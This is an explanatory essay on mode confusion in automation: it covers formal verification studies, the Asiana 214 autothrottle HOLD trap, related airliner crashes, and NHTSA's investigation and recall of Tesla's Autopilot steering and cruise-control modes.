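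*A Formal Methods Approach to the Analysis of Mode Confusion*, by Butler, Miller and colleagues, describes how engineers at NASA and the avionics company Rockwell Collins looked for the same features in a simplified flight guidance system. They stated claims that were probably false, such as "no mode changes without an input from the crew", and asked a theorem-proving program to prove them. The steps that failed showed the exceptions. For example, flying too fast turned on the flight director and activated two modes that nobody had selected. The same technique revealed inputs that the system ignored in some states.

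Joshi and colleagues later applied similar methods to a fuller description. They started with 19 known ways for the system to enter its default roll mode and found two more that people familiar with the design had missed. They also found that the effect of pressing the pilot's flight director switch depended on the copilot's flight director, which the pilot could check only on the copilot's display. They thought this was probably not a significant problem in practice. Neither team analysed software from an aircraft in service. Both found places for pilots and human-factors specialists to examine, but not evidence that pilots were confused.

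Byrnes and Sturton, in *Evaluating a Specification for its Support of Mode Awareness*, applied the approach to the international standard for adaptive cruise control. They checked for four kinds of flaw, three from Leveson's list plus unpredictable mode changes. They found 116 violations and traced them to seven ambiguities. For example, the standard does not specify which mode the system should return to after a driver who has overridden it releases the accelerator. They then simulated a driver who acted on the wrong mode and corrected the mistake after 1.5 seconds. In 62 of the 116 cases, the mistake could lead to a crash that a driver who knew the mode would have avoided.

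That number does not measure how dangerous cruise control is on real roads. The simulated cars started only 4.5 metres apart, at speeds of up to 40 metres per second, so some crashes would be hard to avoid. Byrnes and Sturton also counted every mode change without driver input as a violation, yet adaptive cruise control has to change modes by itself when it catches up with a slower car. Joshi and colleagues point out more generally that designers cannot remove such changes without losing the benefits of automation.

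### What the method needs, and a wider hazard analysis

Someone has to supply the user's model. Rushby suggests taking it from training materials or human factors specialists, and does not think it has to match any particular person's. If no plausible model fits the machine, the design is at fault. But people learn and forget, and what they say in an interview may differ from what they do. Bredereke and Lankenau corrected the problems they found in the wheelchair study, and their program then showed that none remained. That result holds only for Lankenau's model as he had written it down, and a new user's model might differ.

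Analysts can search a design for Leveson's six features without a model of the user, as they did in the flight guidance studies. But according to Rodriguez and colleagues, an earlier study by Leveson's group concluded that identifying this kind of confusion required both a description of the software and a simple model of how the operator saw it.

Even an accurate model may leave out why the error happened. Rushby's method does not cover a pilot who is too busy to look, or who knows the rule but fails to recall it. Rachid Hourizi and Peter Johnson object that people tend to notice whatever confirms the mode they already have in mind. Bredereke and Lankenau reply that their definition allows for this, because it compares the user's expectations with what the user perceives, but they admit that such selective perception would be hard to describe precisely enough for a program to use.

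The machine must also have a known and finite set of states. Real systems often have too many, so analysts simplify them. The wheelchair study reduced a range of speeds to "standing still", "slow" and "fast", and the search still covered about 100,000 states. Researchers can often write down the rules for an autopilot, but this is much harder for a software agent, because the language model chooses each step as it goes and may do something nobody listed. An analyst can still list the possible states of the work, such as whether the agent has run the tests, but cannot be sure of every way the work can move between them.

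Researchers also disagree about how much automated search contributes. In an MIT master's thesis, *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design*, Rodriguez (2000) says that human experts find most of the significant errors in descriptions of complex systems. But Rushby's search found a flaw in the repaired autopilot that Leveson and Palmer had not reported. Both can be true, since experts can judge which problems matter and programs can check every combination.

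Leveson's group at MIT has since developed a method that relies more on the experts. *System theoretic process analysis for identification of sources of mode confusion* (Bishop, Harrington and colleagues, 2023) adapts an existing hazard analysis method, STPA, and uses the Boeing 777 autopilot as an example. Analysts diagram the people and machines that control the system, the commands each can give and the feedback each receives. For each command, they ask when giving or omitting it would be dangerous. They then look for ways a person could misunderstand the system and so make that mistake, and write requirements to prevent it.

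STPA can extend the search for mode confusion beyond the machine and a single user to organisations and their safety culture, so an analyst could ask why pilots had never practised with a particular mode. Analysts do not need a complete list of the machine's states, but they cannot prove that they have found every problem.

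## The autothrottle in the Asiana 214 crash, a function switched on but inactive

The Boeing 777's autothrottle can be on without controlling anything. On 6 July 2013 the pilot of Asiana Airlines Flight 214, arriving in San Francisco from Seoul, put it in that state without realising and expected it to hold his speed. The aircraft slowed, sank and struck the seawall in front of the runway, and three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported on the crash in *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014). James Albright, a pilot who writes about accidents, reproduces long passages from the report, including times and speeds from the flight recorders.

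### The last minutes of the approach

The captain flying the aircraft had 9,684 hours of flying experience but only 33.5 hours, over eight flights, in the 777 (Lacagnina, 2014, *Mismanaged Descent*). The captain monitoring him had 3,208 hours in the 777 but was on his first flight as an instructor. A first officer watched from the seat behind them.

The weather was clear, but the radio signal that marks the descent path was out of service, so the pilot had to judge the descent from the view outside and his other instruments. NTSB investigators William Bramble and Roger Cox wrote in AeroSafety World, the Flight Safety Foundation's magazine, that he had never done this in a 777 outside the simulator and felt stressed about it.

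When the aircraft was about 14 nautical miles from the runway, air traffic control asked the crew to slow to 180 knots and hold that speed until five miles out. The pilot selected the lower speed. The autopilot was controlling speed through pitch, so it raised the nose to slow the aircraft, which made the descent shallower. The crew did not correct this in time, and at five miles the aircraft was about 400 feet too high. Test pilots from Boeing and the FAA later flew the approach from the same point in a simulator. They could not stabilize the approach by 500 feet without exceeding Asiana's descent rate limits.

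The pilot then set the altitude selector to 3,000 feet, the height he would climb to if he abandoned the landing. Less than a minute later, he selected flight level change, a mode that takes the aircraft to the selected altitude and reduces thrust to idle if that altitude is below the aircraft. Bramble said the pilot wanted an idle descent but had apparently forgotten that he had selected 3,000 feet. Because that was above the aircraft, the thrust levers moved forward and the nose rose. The pilot disconnected the autopilot, pulled the levers back to idle and pushed the nose down. Pulling the levers back put the autothrottle in HOLD, a mode in which it does not move the levers or control the speed.

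In the table, heights of 1,000 feet or more are measured from sea level, and lower heights from the surface. The pilots were aiming for 137 knots, five knots above the reference landing speed for the airplane's weight.

| Seconds before impact | Height in feet | Speed in knots | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 84 | 1,550 | 172 | Flight level change became active; the nose and thrust levers began to move for a climb, but the aircraft was still descending |
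| 81 | 1,500 | 169 | The pilot disconnected the autopilot; four seconds later the levers reached idle and the autothrottle went to HOLD |
| 72 | 1,300 | 165 | He selected 137 knots |
| 35 | 500 | 137 | The speed was on target, but the engines were still at idle |
| 26 | 331 | 130 | Lights beside the runway showed the aircraft slightly low |
| 19 | 219 | 122 | The lights showed it significantly low |
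| 11 | 124 | 114 | A chime warned of low speed |
| 7 | 90 | 110 | The instructor said "speed" and pushed the levers forward |
| 3 | 39 | 103 | The aircraft reached its lowest speed |
| 0 | Seawall | 106 | The aircraft struck the wall, with the engines close to full power |

The instructor recalled seeing 120 knots at about 200 feet, about 18 seconds before impact, and thinking that the autothrottle might not be working. He pushed the levers forward about 11 seconds later. According to the NTSB's performance study, the crew could probably still have climbed away when the chime sounded, but not after that, so he probably noticed the low speed early enough to save the aircraft but acted too late.

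### How the speed was left to nobody

Before the pilot selected flight level change, the autothrottle was in SPEED mode and held the selected speed by adjusting engine thrust. In flight level change, the autopilot holds the speed by adjusting the pitch. When the pilot disconnected the autopilot three seconds later, he took over control of the pitch and therefore of the speed. But he was using pitch to control the descent, and he left the engines at idle because he thought the autothrottle would increase thrust when needed. Neither he nor the autothrottle was holding the speed, although the autothrottle's switches stayed on throughout.

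Roger Cox of the NTSB explains in *Automation exceptions and flight path management* (2014) that on older aircraft, a pilot who wanted to adjust the thrust briefly had to disengage the autothrottle. HOLD lets the pilot move the thrust levers while the autothrottle stays engaged. The mode is also normal in a flight level change descent, after the levers reach idle. Flight 214 had already descended through 6,300 feet in HOLD without trouble, because the autopilot was controlling the speed through pitch. The autothrottle returned to SPEED mode when the pilot selected a different pitch mode. HOLD was dangerous only later, when nothing else was controlling the speed.

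The 777 also had a protection against low speed, which pilots call "wake-up". If a pilot disconnected the autothrottle and the speed then fell too low for one second, the autothrottle would engage by itself and restore the selected speed. With the flaps set for landing, the threshold was eight knots below the reference speed of 132, or 124 knots on this flight. But in HOLD the autothrottle was already engaged, even though it was not moving the levers, so wake-up did not activate.

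| State of the autothrottle | What it did if the speed fell too low | What the pilot expected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engaged in SPEED mode | Added thrust to hold the selected speed | Added thrust |
| Disconnected | Woke up and restored the selected speed | Added thrust |
| Engaged in HOLD | Nothing | Added thrust |

The pilot would thus have been better protected with the autothrottle off. Robert Sumwalt, who was on the NTSB's board at the time, later wrote an article for Informa Markets quoting its finding that the wake-up function, if available, would probably have added power about 20 seconds before impact, which "may have prevented the accident".

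The pilot told investigators that the autothrottle would always maintain the selected speed as long as it was on. He believed that if he moved the levers by hand, it would take over again when he let go. He also thought it would command full go-around thrust at the minimum speed, as a similar protection does on the Airbus A320, which he had flown as a captain since 2007. According to Sumwalt, pulling the nose up to regain the glide path, as the pilot did at San Francisco, would have worked on the Airbus. The pilot acted on his false belief when he raised the nose without adding thrust, and that is better evidence of mode confusion than what he said afterwards.

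Selecting flight level change was a different error. If the pilot forgot the 3,000-foot setting, he misjudged where the automation would take the aircraft, and he found out within seconds because the thrust levers moved. But he did not discover that the autothrottle had stopped controlling speed until the aircraft was dangerously slow.

The autothrottle would leave HOLD if the aircraft reached the selected altitude or if a pilot chose a new mode, turned off the autothrottle's arming switches, or pushed the thrust past its limit. It would also return to SPEED mode if the autopilot and both pilots' flight directors were off. Asiana's pilots had an informal practice of turning off both flight directors for a visual approach and then turning the monitoring pilot's back on. On this flight, the flying pilot's was turned off 67 seconds before impact, but the instructor's stayed on. Both men later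 said the instructor had followed the practice, but the recorder showed that the flight directors were never off together. If they had been, even briefly, the autothrottle would have held 137 knots.

The pilots could easily have restored the speed control this way without knowing it had stopped. They would then have been right that the autothrottle was holding the speed, but only by luck, like the driver who assumes that the cruise control in a borrowed car is on. According to the NTSB's *Operational Factors*, slides for the board's meeting, the 777's operating and training manuals did not mention the practice.

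### What the pilots and their instructors knew

The pilot had seen wake-up work in the simulator, and he told investigators he was "astonished" by it. But the demonstration did not show that HOLD could prevent it, and the training slides did not mention this exception, according to Cox. Everything he had seen was consistent with the autothrottle always protecting the speed. He admitted that he was not confident in his understanding of the system and needed to study it more.

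A ground instructor had warned the pilot's class that the autothrottle sometimes failed to maintain speed. He had experienced this on three approaches and called it an "anomaly", although Boeing had designed the system to work that way. Cox says that Asiana neither added the warning to its manuals nor asked Boeing about it. Sumwalt thinks the instructor may have mentioned the problem only in passing. If the pilot did hear the warning, he did not apply it when he needed it, much like the trainees Sarter watched learning to fly the 737.

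Accounts of Boeing's manuals differ. Sumwalt says neither the manuals nor Asiana's training mentioned the problem. Cox says the operating manual was "less than clear" about it. Asiana's chief 777 pilot told investigators that the manual contained the information but the airline's training course did not. An instructor who had taught in Asiana's simulators since 2006 said he learned of it only when Boeing updated the manual in 2012. This testimony fits Cox's description better than Sumwalt's, since it suggests the information was probably in the manual but hard to find or understand.

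The investigators asked four Asiana pilots, at least three of them instructors, what the autothrottle would do if a pilot in flight level change mode pulled the levers back. Two correctly said that it would go to HOLD and stay there until the pilot chose another pitch mode. One did not know. The fourth thought, as the accident pilot had, that it would stay in SPEED mode and move the levers forward when the pilot let go. Four people are too few to estimate how common this misunderstanding was, but the accident pilot was not the only one who had it. Some 777 pilots already called the problem the "FLCH trap", after the label on the flight level change button.

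Regulators had encountered this behavior three years before the crash. In 2010 an FAA pilot with 500 hours in the 777 was testing the Boeing 787, whose autothrottle follows essentially the same logic. He was alarmed when it stayed in HOLD and let the speed fall, and reported it to the officials certifying the aircraft. The European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) raised the same concern after its own test flights in 2011. It told Boeing that the 787 would be safer if wake-up worked in every mode, and warned that inconsistent automation had been a strong contributor to past accidents.

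Boeing responded with clearer guidance in the 787 manuals. In a statement attached to the NTSB's report, Sumwalt wrote that nothing was done for the 777. However, the simulator instructor recalled a 2012 update to the 777 manual, which suggests that Boeing did something, but evidently too little to inform Asiana's instructors.

Pilots learn much of this on the job. Bramble cited a 2012 study in which 60 per cent of pilots said they had not felt comfortable with their aircraft's automation until they had flown the aircraft in airline service for about three months. The pilot of Flight 214 had been flying the Boeing 777 in airline service for three weeks.

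### Causes, and the positions of Asiana and Boeing

The NTSB named four parts to the probable cause:

- The crew mismanaged the descent.
- The pilot unintentionally deactivated the automatic speed control.
- The crew did not monitor the speed adequately.
- The crew were late to abandon the landing after noticing that the aircraft was too low and slow.

Bramble said that the order was chronological, and that the investigators also considered it important that the other two pilots failed to notice the deactivation. The NTSB's summary page, *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, lists five contributing factors: the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot, which Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training described inadequately; the crew's nonstandard communication about those systems; the pilot's inadequate training in visual approaches; the instructor's inadequate supervision; and fatigue.

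Mode confusion explains only part of the accident. The aircraft was already too high before the autothrottle went to HOLD. At 500 feet it was descending too fast with too little thrust, so the crew should have abandoned the approach regardless of the autothrottle. But the NTSB noted that airline pilots continue about 97 per cent of unstable approaches to a landing.

In documents filed in March 2014, before the board reached its conclusions, Asiana accepted some of the blame, saying that its pilots had failed to maintain speed but that the autothrottle was flawed (Los Angeles Times, *Asiana faults automatic throttles in doomed flight*, 2014). The airline argued that the autothrottle's inconsistent logic had disabled the low-speed protection and that the warning came too late for the crew to recover (AIN, 2014). It wanted the FAA to make Boeing change the 777's cockpit design, including the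 low-speed alert. Boeing replied that the autothrottle had worked properly and that the pilots were solely to blame.

In June 2014 the NTSB found fault with both Asiana and Boeing. The Los Angeles Times' *Asiana pilots failed to monitor airspeed and altitude, NTSB says* (2014) reported that Asiana agreed with the findings and welcomed the attention to the autothrottle's complexity. AirlineRatings' *Controversy in the wake of NTSB's Asiana 214 findings* reported that Boeing strongly disputed the findings about that complexity.

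Cox agrees with Boeing that the automation worked exactly as designed, but that does not make the pilots solely to blame, because the design was part of the reason they misunderstood it. Pilots normally lose a system's protection by switching it off, but on the 777 they lost it by moving the levers while leaving the autothrottle on. An experienced test pilot had made the same mistake on the 787.

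### Should the crew simply have watched their speed?

Arguably, the details of HOLD hardly matter, because the pilots' airspeed displays were correct throughout and any of them could have noticed the low speed and pushed the levers forward. The speed was below the target for 28 seconds before the instructor did so. Cox finds it hard to understand why nobody acted sooner, in clear weather with the runway in view. He writes that the crew would have landed safely if they had set normal approach thrust at 500 feet, and that they should have corrected the speed and flight path first, whatever the autothrottle was doing.

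The NTSB included inadequate monitoring of airspeed in the probable cause, and a crew who watched the speed would have avoided the crash even if they misunderstood the autothrottle's HOLD mode. None of the three pilots could remember where the thrust levers had been during the last minutes of the approach.

However, the objection does not explain why three qualified pilots stopped watching the speed. According to the NTSB, the instructor missed the low speed for about 17 seconds and the pilot flying missed it for at least 24. Bramble argued that pilots look where they expect something to need their attention, and that these three concentrated on the glide path and the landing checklist because they believed the autothrottle was controlling the speed. He cited decades of research showing that people monitor automated parts of a task less as their manual work increases, and said that practice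 and training do not easily eliminate the tendency.

The crew's conversation fits this explanation. About 74 seconds before impact, the instructor said "speed". The pilot replied with the target, 137 knots, and selected it, as if that were all he needed to do. The observer then called out three times that the aircraft was descending too fast, and the pilots responded, but nobody mentioned airspeed again until seven seconds before impact.

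The speed display also briefly matched the mistaken belief that the autothrottle was holding the speed. At 500 feet, where Asiana's pilots had to decide whether the approach was stable, the speed was exactly 137 knots. It was still falling, but a pilot who glanced at the display would have seen the number he expected. The thrust levers were at idle, and the engines were turning at 24 per cent of their rated speed instead of about 56 per cent. Those readings would have shown a pilot who thought to check them that the autothrottle was not holding the speed.

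The mode display correctly showed HOLD, with a green box around the label for the first ten seconds, but none of the pilots recalled seeing it. The pilot had not announced that he was selecting flight level change, and the instructor was busy with the flaps. Even if the pilot had read the label, he might have drawn the wrong conclusion, because he believed the autothrottle would move the levers again once he let go.

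The NTSB is cautious about how much the false belief contributed. It says the poor monitoring "likely resulted from expectancy, increased workload, fatigue, and automation reliance", without saying which mattered most. Investigators cannot test whether the same tired crew would have monitored better if they had understood HOLD. The pilot may also have missed the loss of speed because he had not trimmed the aircraft. Trimming would have relieved him of having to pull on the control column. Since he was already pulling with 15 or 20 pounds of force, he could less easily feel the extra pull that a slowing aircraft requires.

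The false belief about the autothrottle explains the last few seconds less well, because by then the instructor had noticed the low speed and suspected a problem with the autothrottle. Investigators attributed the delay in calling a go-around partly to surprise and partly to confusion over roles, since each captain thought the other was responsible for the call. Like the false belief, this confusion was about who was handling part of the job, but it arose between two people.

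### What changed after the investigation

The NTSB made 27 recommendations, 15 of them to the FAA. Its *Safety Recommendation* (2014), a letter to the FAA dated 16 July, recommends requiring better 777 training on the autothrottle's modes and wake-up logic. It also recommends that the low-speed demonstration that had impressed the pilot show when the protection does not work. The letter calls for a review of how the 777 controls airspeed, to help manufacturers make future systems more intuitive, and for new requirements for low-speed warnings. The existing alert was meant for cruise and did not account for an aircraft's low height on approach or the time its engines take to respond. The board also asked Asiana to let its pilots fly manually more often, because the airline's policy was to use as much automation as possible.

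The board was more hesitant about the design. It asked Boeing to "develop and evaluate" a change that would keep the aircraft above a minimum combination of speed, height and thrust, according to Business Insurance's *US investigators propose review of flight controls after Asiana crash*. Sumwalt wanted the board to recommend that Boeing redesign the wake-up logic, but he lost the vote 3-1. The vote is surprising, given the board's finding that a working wake-up function might have prevented the crash. The majority may have preferred to ask for an evaluation because it left Boeing free to decide against a change.

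AOPA, the American association of private aircraft owners and pilots, reported in 2014 that the recipients had already acted on many of the recommendations. Cox said later that year that Asiana had added straight-in visual approaches to its training.

Sumwalt writes that Boeing modified the 777's autothrottle a few years after the crash so that it wakes up even in HOLD. He does not give a date or say how many aircraft have the new logic. If he is right, Boeing made the change that the board had declined to recommend, and the accident pilot's mistaken belief about wake-up would now be correct.

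Training alone seems to have been a weaker remedy. Four years after the accident, Sumwalt rode in the cockpit of a United Airlines 777 and asked the captain whether the autothrottle would wake up in HOLD. The captain got it wrong, even though pilots had discussed the crash widely by then.

### Amsterdam in 2009 and Dubai in 2016

In two other crashes, the engines were also at idle when the crew needed thrust, but the autothrottle was on and in a different mode.

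In February 2009, Turkish Airlines Flight 1951, a Boeing 737, crashed short of the runway at Amsterdam. A faulty radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground, gave a false low reading, so the autothrottle pulled the thrust levers back to idle, as it normally does just before touchdown, while the aircraft was still well above the ground. In the Asiana crash at San Francisco, the autothrottle had left the levers where the pilot put them. At Amsterdam it was still controlling thrust but had stopped holding the speed, which is a separate subfunction, so a crew could have been right that it was controlling thrust and still wrongly believed that it was holding the speed.

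At Dubai in 2016 the autothrottle was in IDLE mode. The Emirates commander pushed the go-around switch and expected climb power, whereas the Asiana pilot thought the automation would control the speed without any action from him. The Dubai crew also had less time to discover the mistake than the crew at San Francisco, where the autothrottle was in HOLD for more than a minute before the instructor moved the levers.

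The modification Sumwalt describes would not have corrected the false altitude reading at Amsterdam or made the switch work on the ground at Dubai. The Dubai crew would not have learned about that switch from training on HOLD either.

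## Steering and speed control in Tesla's Autopilot, which can be on separately

At San Francisco, the autothrottle stopped controlling the speed while its switches stayed on. Similarly, Tesla's Autopilot can stop steering while it continues to control the speed, which leaves the car moving with nobody steering.

*Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), the closing summary of an investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), defines Autopilot as the simultaneous use of Traffic-Aware Cruise Control (Tesla's adaptive cruise control) and Autosteer (its lane centring). Tesla classes the combination as Level 2 on SAE's driving automation scale, which means that the driver must supervise it at all times.

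According to the February 2026 edition of Tesla's owner's manual, cruise control is active whenever Autosteer is. The car therefore has three states: neither function on, cruise control only, and both. The invented car with one lamp could be in the same three states.

### What each action cancels

On a 2018 Model 3, moving the gear lever down once turns on cruise control. According to Tesla's *Traffic-Aware Cruise Control*, moving it down twice in quick succession also turns on Autosteer, if the driver has enabled it in the settings. A driver who moves the lever only once, or twice but too slowly, could therefore get speed control without steering. On a straight road, the car would at first behave much as it does with both functions on.

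When Autosteer and cruise control are both on, the effect of turning the wheel depends on the car's settings. According to Tesla's 2018 manual, steering by hand cancels Autosteer but leaves cruise control active until the driver presses the brake or moves the lever up. The 2020 manual adds that even a slight turning force cancels Autosteer. A recall in December 2023 introduced a choice of settings. *Autopilot Features*, a chapter of Tesla's manual, states as of March 2025 that steering by hand cancels only Autosteer on cars set to Double Click, but cancels both functions on cars set to Single Click.

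| What the driver does | Steering | Speed control |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turns the wheel, on the older design or with Double Click | Cancels | Stays on |
| Turns the wheel, with Single Click | Cancels | Cancels |
| Presses the brake | Cancels | Cancels |
| Moves the gear lever up (2018 and 2020 Model 3) | Cancels | Cancels |
| Presses the accelerator | Stays on | Does not brake while the driver holds the pedal down |

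Other events that cancel Autosteer include opening a door, automatic emergency braking, and exceeding a maximum speed, which was 150 km/h in the 2018 and 2020 manuals and 140 km/h in the 2025 edition. Autosteer can also turn itself off when it can't steer the car, sounding a warning and displaying a message.

When cruise control cancels, a Tesla's electric motor slows the car, as it does whenever the driver lifts off the accelerator. A driver who accidentally cancels Autosteer with the Single Click setting therefore feels the car slow down. With Double Click, the car keeps its speed, so the driver loses the most noticeable sign that Autosteer has turned off.

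The remaining signs are on the screen and in the speakers. The December 2024 edition of the same chapter from Tesla describes a separate indicator for each function. The set speed appears in blue while the cruise control is holding it, and a steering wheel icon and the lane markings turn blue while Autosteer is steering. When Autosteer cancels, a chime sounds and the icon either turns grey, which means Autosteer is available but not steering, or disappears, which means it is unavailable.

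This display would probably pass the test that Joshi and colleagues applied to their flight guidance system, since each of the three states looks different. But on a Model 3, the steering icon is in the top corner of a touchscreen in the middle of the car, so drivers who are watching the road, as Tesla instructs, do not have it in view and must rely on the chime, which sounds once.

Aircraft autopilots have also partially disconnected. *Can Drivers Construct Accurate Understanding of Tesla's Autopilot?* (Salehi, Gaspar and colleagues, 2025) cites the loss of Aeroflot Flight 593 in 1994 as a reason for giving clear feedback, through more than one sense, when automation turns off. The captain had let his teenage son sit at the controls. The boy's sustained pressure on the wheel disconnected the autopilot's control of roll while it went on controlling pitch, and a light but no sound marked the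 change. The aircraft banked steeply and crashed, killing all 75 people on board. Tesla's chime is an improvement on that aircraft's silent warning.

Tesla's Autopilot checks for hands on the wheel partly by sensing small turning forces, and it warns drivers who apply none. Too much force cancels automatic steering, so drivers can switch it off by accident when they tug at the wheel to silence a warning.

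### The accelerator and the Key Largo crash

A driver who presses the accelerator controls the speed while the car keeps steering, because the pedal is not on Tesla's 2020 list of things that cancel Autosteer. The cruise control will not brake while the pedal is pressed. It resumes control of the speed when the driver releases the pedal, as Degani's did on the motorway ramp.

In April 2019, a man driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged near Key Largo, Florida, dropped his phone and bent down to look for it with his foot still on the accelerator. Autosteer stayed on, but pressing the accelerator overrode the automatic braking. The car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light, went through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed a young woman and badly injured the man with her.

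The driver testified at a 2025 trial that he had thought of Autopilot as something that would help him if he made a mistake. If he expected the car to brake while he was pressing the accelerator, he was wrong about what it was handling at that moment, which is mode confusion. But his testimony also fits a general trust in the car, without any thought about the pedal. A steering icon would not have helped him, since Autosteer was on.

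### What NHTSA found in 956 crashes

NHTSA began investigating Autopilot in August 2021, after eleven incidents involving Teslas using Autosteer and stationary emergency vehicles. It upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, EA22002, in June 2022 and closed it on 25 April 2024. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) describes the agency's review of 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use.

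They examined 446 of these, from January 2018 to August 2022, in detail, using video, data logs and the cars' event recorders. For the other 510, reported over the following year, they relied mostly on Tesla's written accounts, with video or logs for some. They set aside 489 crashes, for example because there was too little data, another vehicle was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. They sorted the remaining 467 into three groups:

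| Type of crash | Crashes | Fatal crashes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The front of the car hit a vehicle, object or person in its path | 211 | 13 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 0 |
| The driver accidentally cancelled Autosteer and the cruise control stayed on | 111 | 0 |

The 111 crashes in the last group are the closest match to mode confusion. In the 55 that NHTSA examined in detail, the driver appeared to have turned off Autosteer "inadvertently or unknowingly". Some drivers turned the wheel hard enough to cancel Autosteer, and the car then drifted out of its lane. Others made several smaller inputs that changed the car's direction. The car typically left the road without first hitting another vehicle. One person was injured in the 55 crashes.

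In 43 of the 55 crashes, the driver had overridden the steering less than five seconds earlier. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 145 metres in five seconds. A Tesla driver who misses the chime may not have time to notice that automatic steering is off before crashing. The Asiana crew had more than a minute to notice that the autothrottle was in HOLD, but they didn't.

NHTSA has good evidence of what the cars did, because the logs record when Autosteer cancelled. It has to infer what the drivers believed, and it words this cautiously. A driver who thought Autosteer was on would let the car drift, but so would one who had fallen asleep with a hand on the wheel, and the logs would look much the same. NHTSA identifies the key contributor as drivers' disengagement from the task combined with the system's design. It does not try to separate drivers who wrongly believed Autosteer was on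 from drivers who were not thinking about the steering at all.

The 111 crashes may also leave out some cases of mode confusion. A driver who believes Autopilot is on when it never engaged has not cancelled anything. If that driver crashes and blames Autopilot, the logs will show that it was off, and NHTSA would probably have put the crash among the 81, seven of them fatal, that it excluded as unrelated or lacking full Autopilot engagement. The published figures don't show how many of the 81, if any, involved a driver who sincerely thought the car was steering, because crashes followed by false claims would be in the same group.

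The counts don't give a rate either. Tesla mostly learns of a crash through its own data link when an airbag or similar device fires, and NHTSA reports that only 18 per cent of crashes known to the police involve an airbag deployment. A car that slides off the road at low speed may never appear in the data. NHTSA also had no count of drivers who cancelled Autosteer by accident, noticed and carried on safely. There are probably many, because cancelling it takes so little force.

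### Drivers who were not watching the road

The 211 frontal collisions killed 14 people and are the more serious problem, but most of them probably had a different cause. Autopilot was on, and the driver had stopped watching for hazards. NHTSA could work out for 109 of them how long an attentive driver would have had to see the danger:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
| --- | --- |
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
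| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

NHTSA had data on how the driver reacted in 135 incidents. In 82 per cent of them the driver braked less than a second before the impact or not at all, and in 78 per cent the driver steered that late or not at all. In July 2023, a Model Y on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia, hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. In March 2023, another Model Y hit a child getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have avoided the Virginia crash and either avoided the North Carolina crash or made it less severe.

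These drivers may have believed that the car was watching the road for them. If so, the mistake is hard to classify. A driver who relied on the cruise control to stop behind a fire engine overestimated what it could do, but one who thought nobody needed to watch the road misunderstood whose job that was. The crash data don't show whether a driver made either mistake or knew the risk and looked at a phone anyway.

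NHTSA blamed the combination of a permissive system and weak checks on the driver. The drivers who crashed had met Tesla's own criteria for being engaged. The agency called Tesla an "industry outlier" for this combination. It also criticised the name Autopilot, which suggests that the car drives itself. Other carmakers use words such as "assist" or "team".

NHTSA also compared how cars respond when a driver corrects the steering. Autopilot resisted the correction, and Autosteer turned off if the driver persisted. The other makers' systems that NHTSA tested paused lane centring, then resumed it without further action by the driver. NHTSA thought Tesla's approach could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering. The other makers' approach is also the fix that helped the driver of the invented car, even if she never looked at her lamp.

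### The recall of December 2023

Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 after two months of meetings with NHTSA. It covered 2,031,220 cars, essentially all those sold in the US with Autosteer. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as controls that may not be sufficient to prevent driver misuse. One risk it lists is that drivers may "fail to recognize when the feature is canceled or not engaged". Drivers can therefore miss that Autosteer has canceled or that it was never engaged, and NHTSA's crash categories leave out one of these mistakes.

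Tesla stated in the same report that it disagreed with NHTSA's analysis and was recalling the cars to resolve the investigation. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that Tesla has repeatedly said Autopilot does not make a car self-driving and is meant for an attentive driver with hands on the wheel. A driver who followed that instruction would be safe whether Autosteer was on or off, but people watch an automated task less closely. The argument that the Asiana crew should simply have watched their speed has the same weakness.

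"Misuse" is also an odd word for a driver who doesn't know that Autosteer has cancelled. Reading a phone at 70 miles per hour is misuse, but a driver who corrects the steering and then relaxes their grip may simply not realize that the correction cancelled Autosteer.

The remedy was a software update, starting with version 2023.44.30. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer*, a page for owners, assured them that it would not disable Autosteer. NHTSA later listed the five parts of the remedy in a letter to the company, NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024):

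| Problem | Change |
| --- | --- |
| Mode confusion | An option to turn on Autopilot with a single pull of the lever; with it, an accidental steering override cancels both functions and the car slows |
| Drivers can use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
| Drivers stop paying attention as soon as they engage it | More monitoring just after engagement |
| Drivers stop paying attention later | A one-week suspension after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera |
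| Alerts are small and badly placed | Larger text, higher on the screen, on the Model 3 and Model Y |

Only the single-pull option deals directly with confusion about which function is on. It is the same as the first repair to the invented car, in which a nudge of the wheel turns off everything. Overriding the steering therefore no longer leaves cruise control on alone. Because one pull requests both functions, a driver also can't lose the steering by botching a second pull. As with the first repair, the drawback is that the car slows whenever the driver overrides the steering.

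The other changes mostly aim to keep drivers attentive while Autosteer is on. They would do little for a driver who wrongly thinks it is on, because the extra checks begin when Autosteer engages.

### Whether the remedy worked

NHTSA closed its investigation and opened a new one into the recall remedy on the same day. *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (NHTSA, 2024) cites concerns about crashes in cars that already had the update and about the results of the agency's own tests. The agency had identified 20 such crashes, none with a reported injury. Nine were frontal collisions, six involved a loss of grip, and in five the driver had accidentally cancelled Autosteer while the cruise control stayed on.

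Those five are a quarter of the total, about the same share as before the recall. That comparison is weak evidence of whether the risk fell, because there were so few crashes and no figures for the distance the updated cars had driven. The type of crash is more informative, because it shows that single pull was presumably off in these five cars. If it had been on, the override would have cancelled the cruise control too.

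That would not be surprising, because Tesla left the setting off by default in cars that were already on the road when they received the update. Owners had to find it in a menu, and NHTSA's testers could change it while driving. The testers also covered the cabin camera and found no difference between cars before and after the update in when the driver warnings began.

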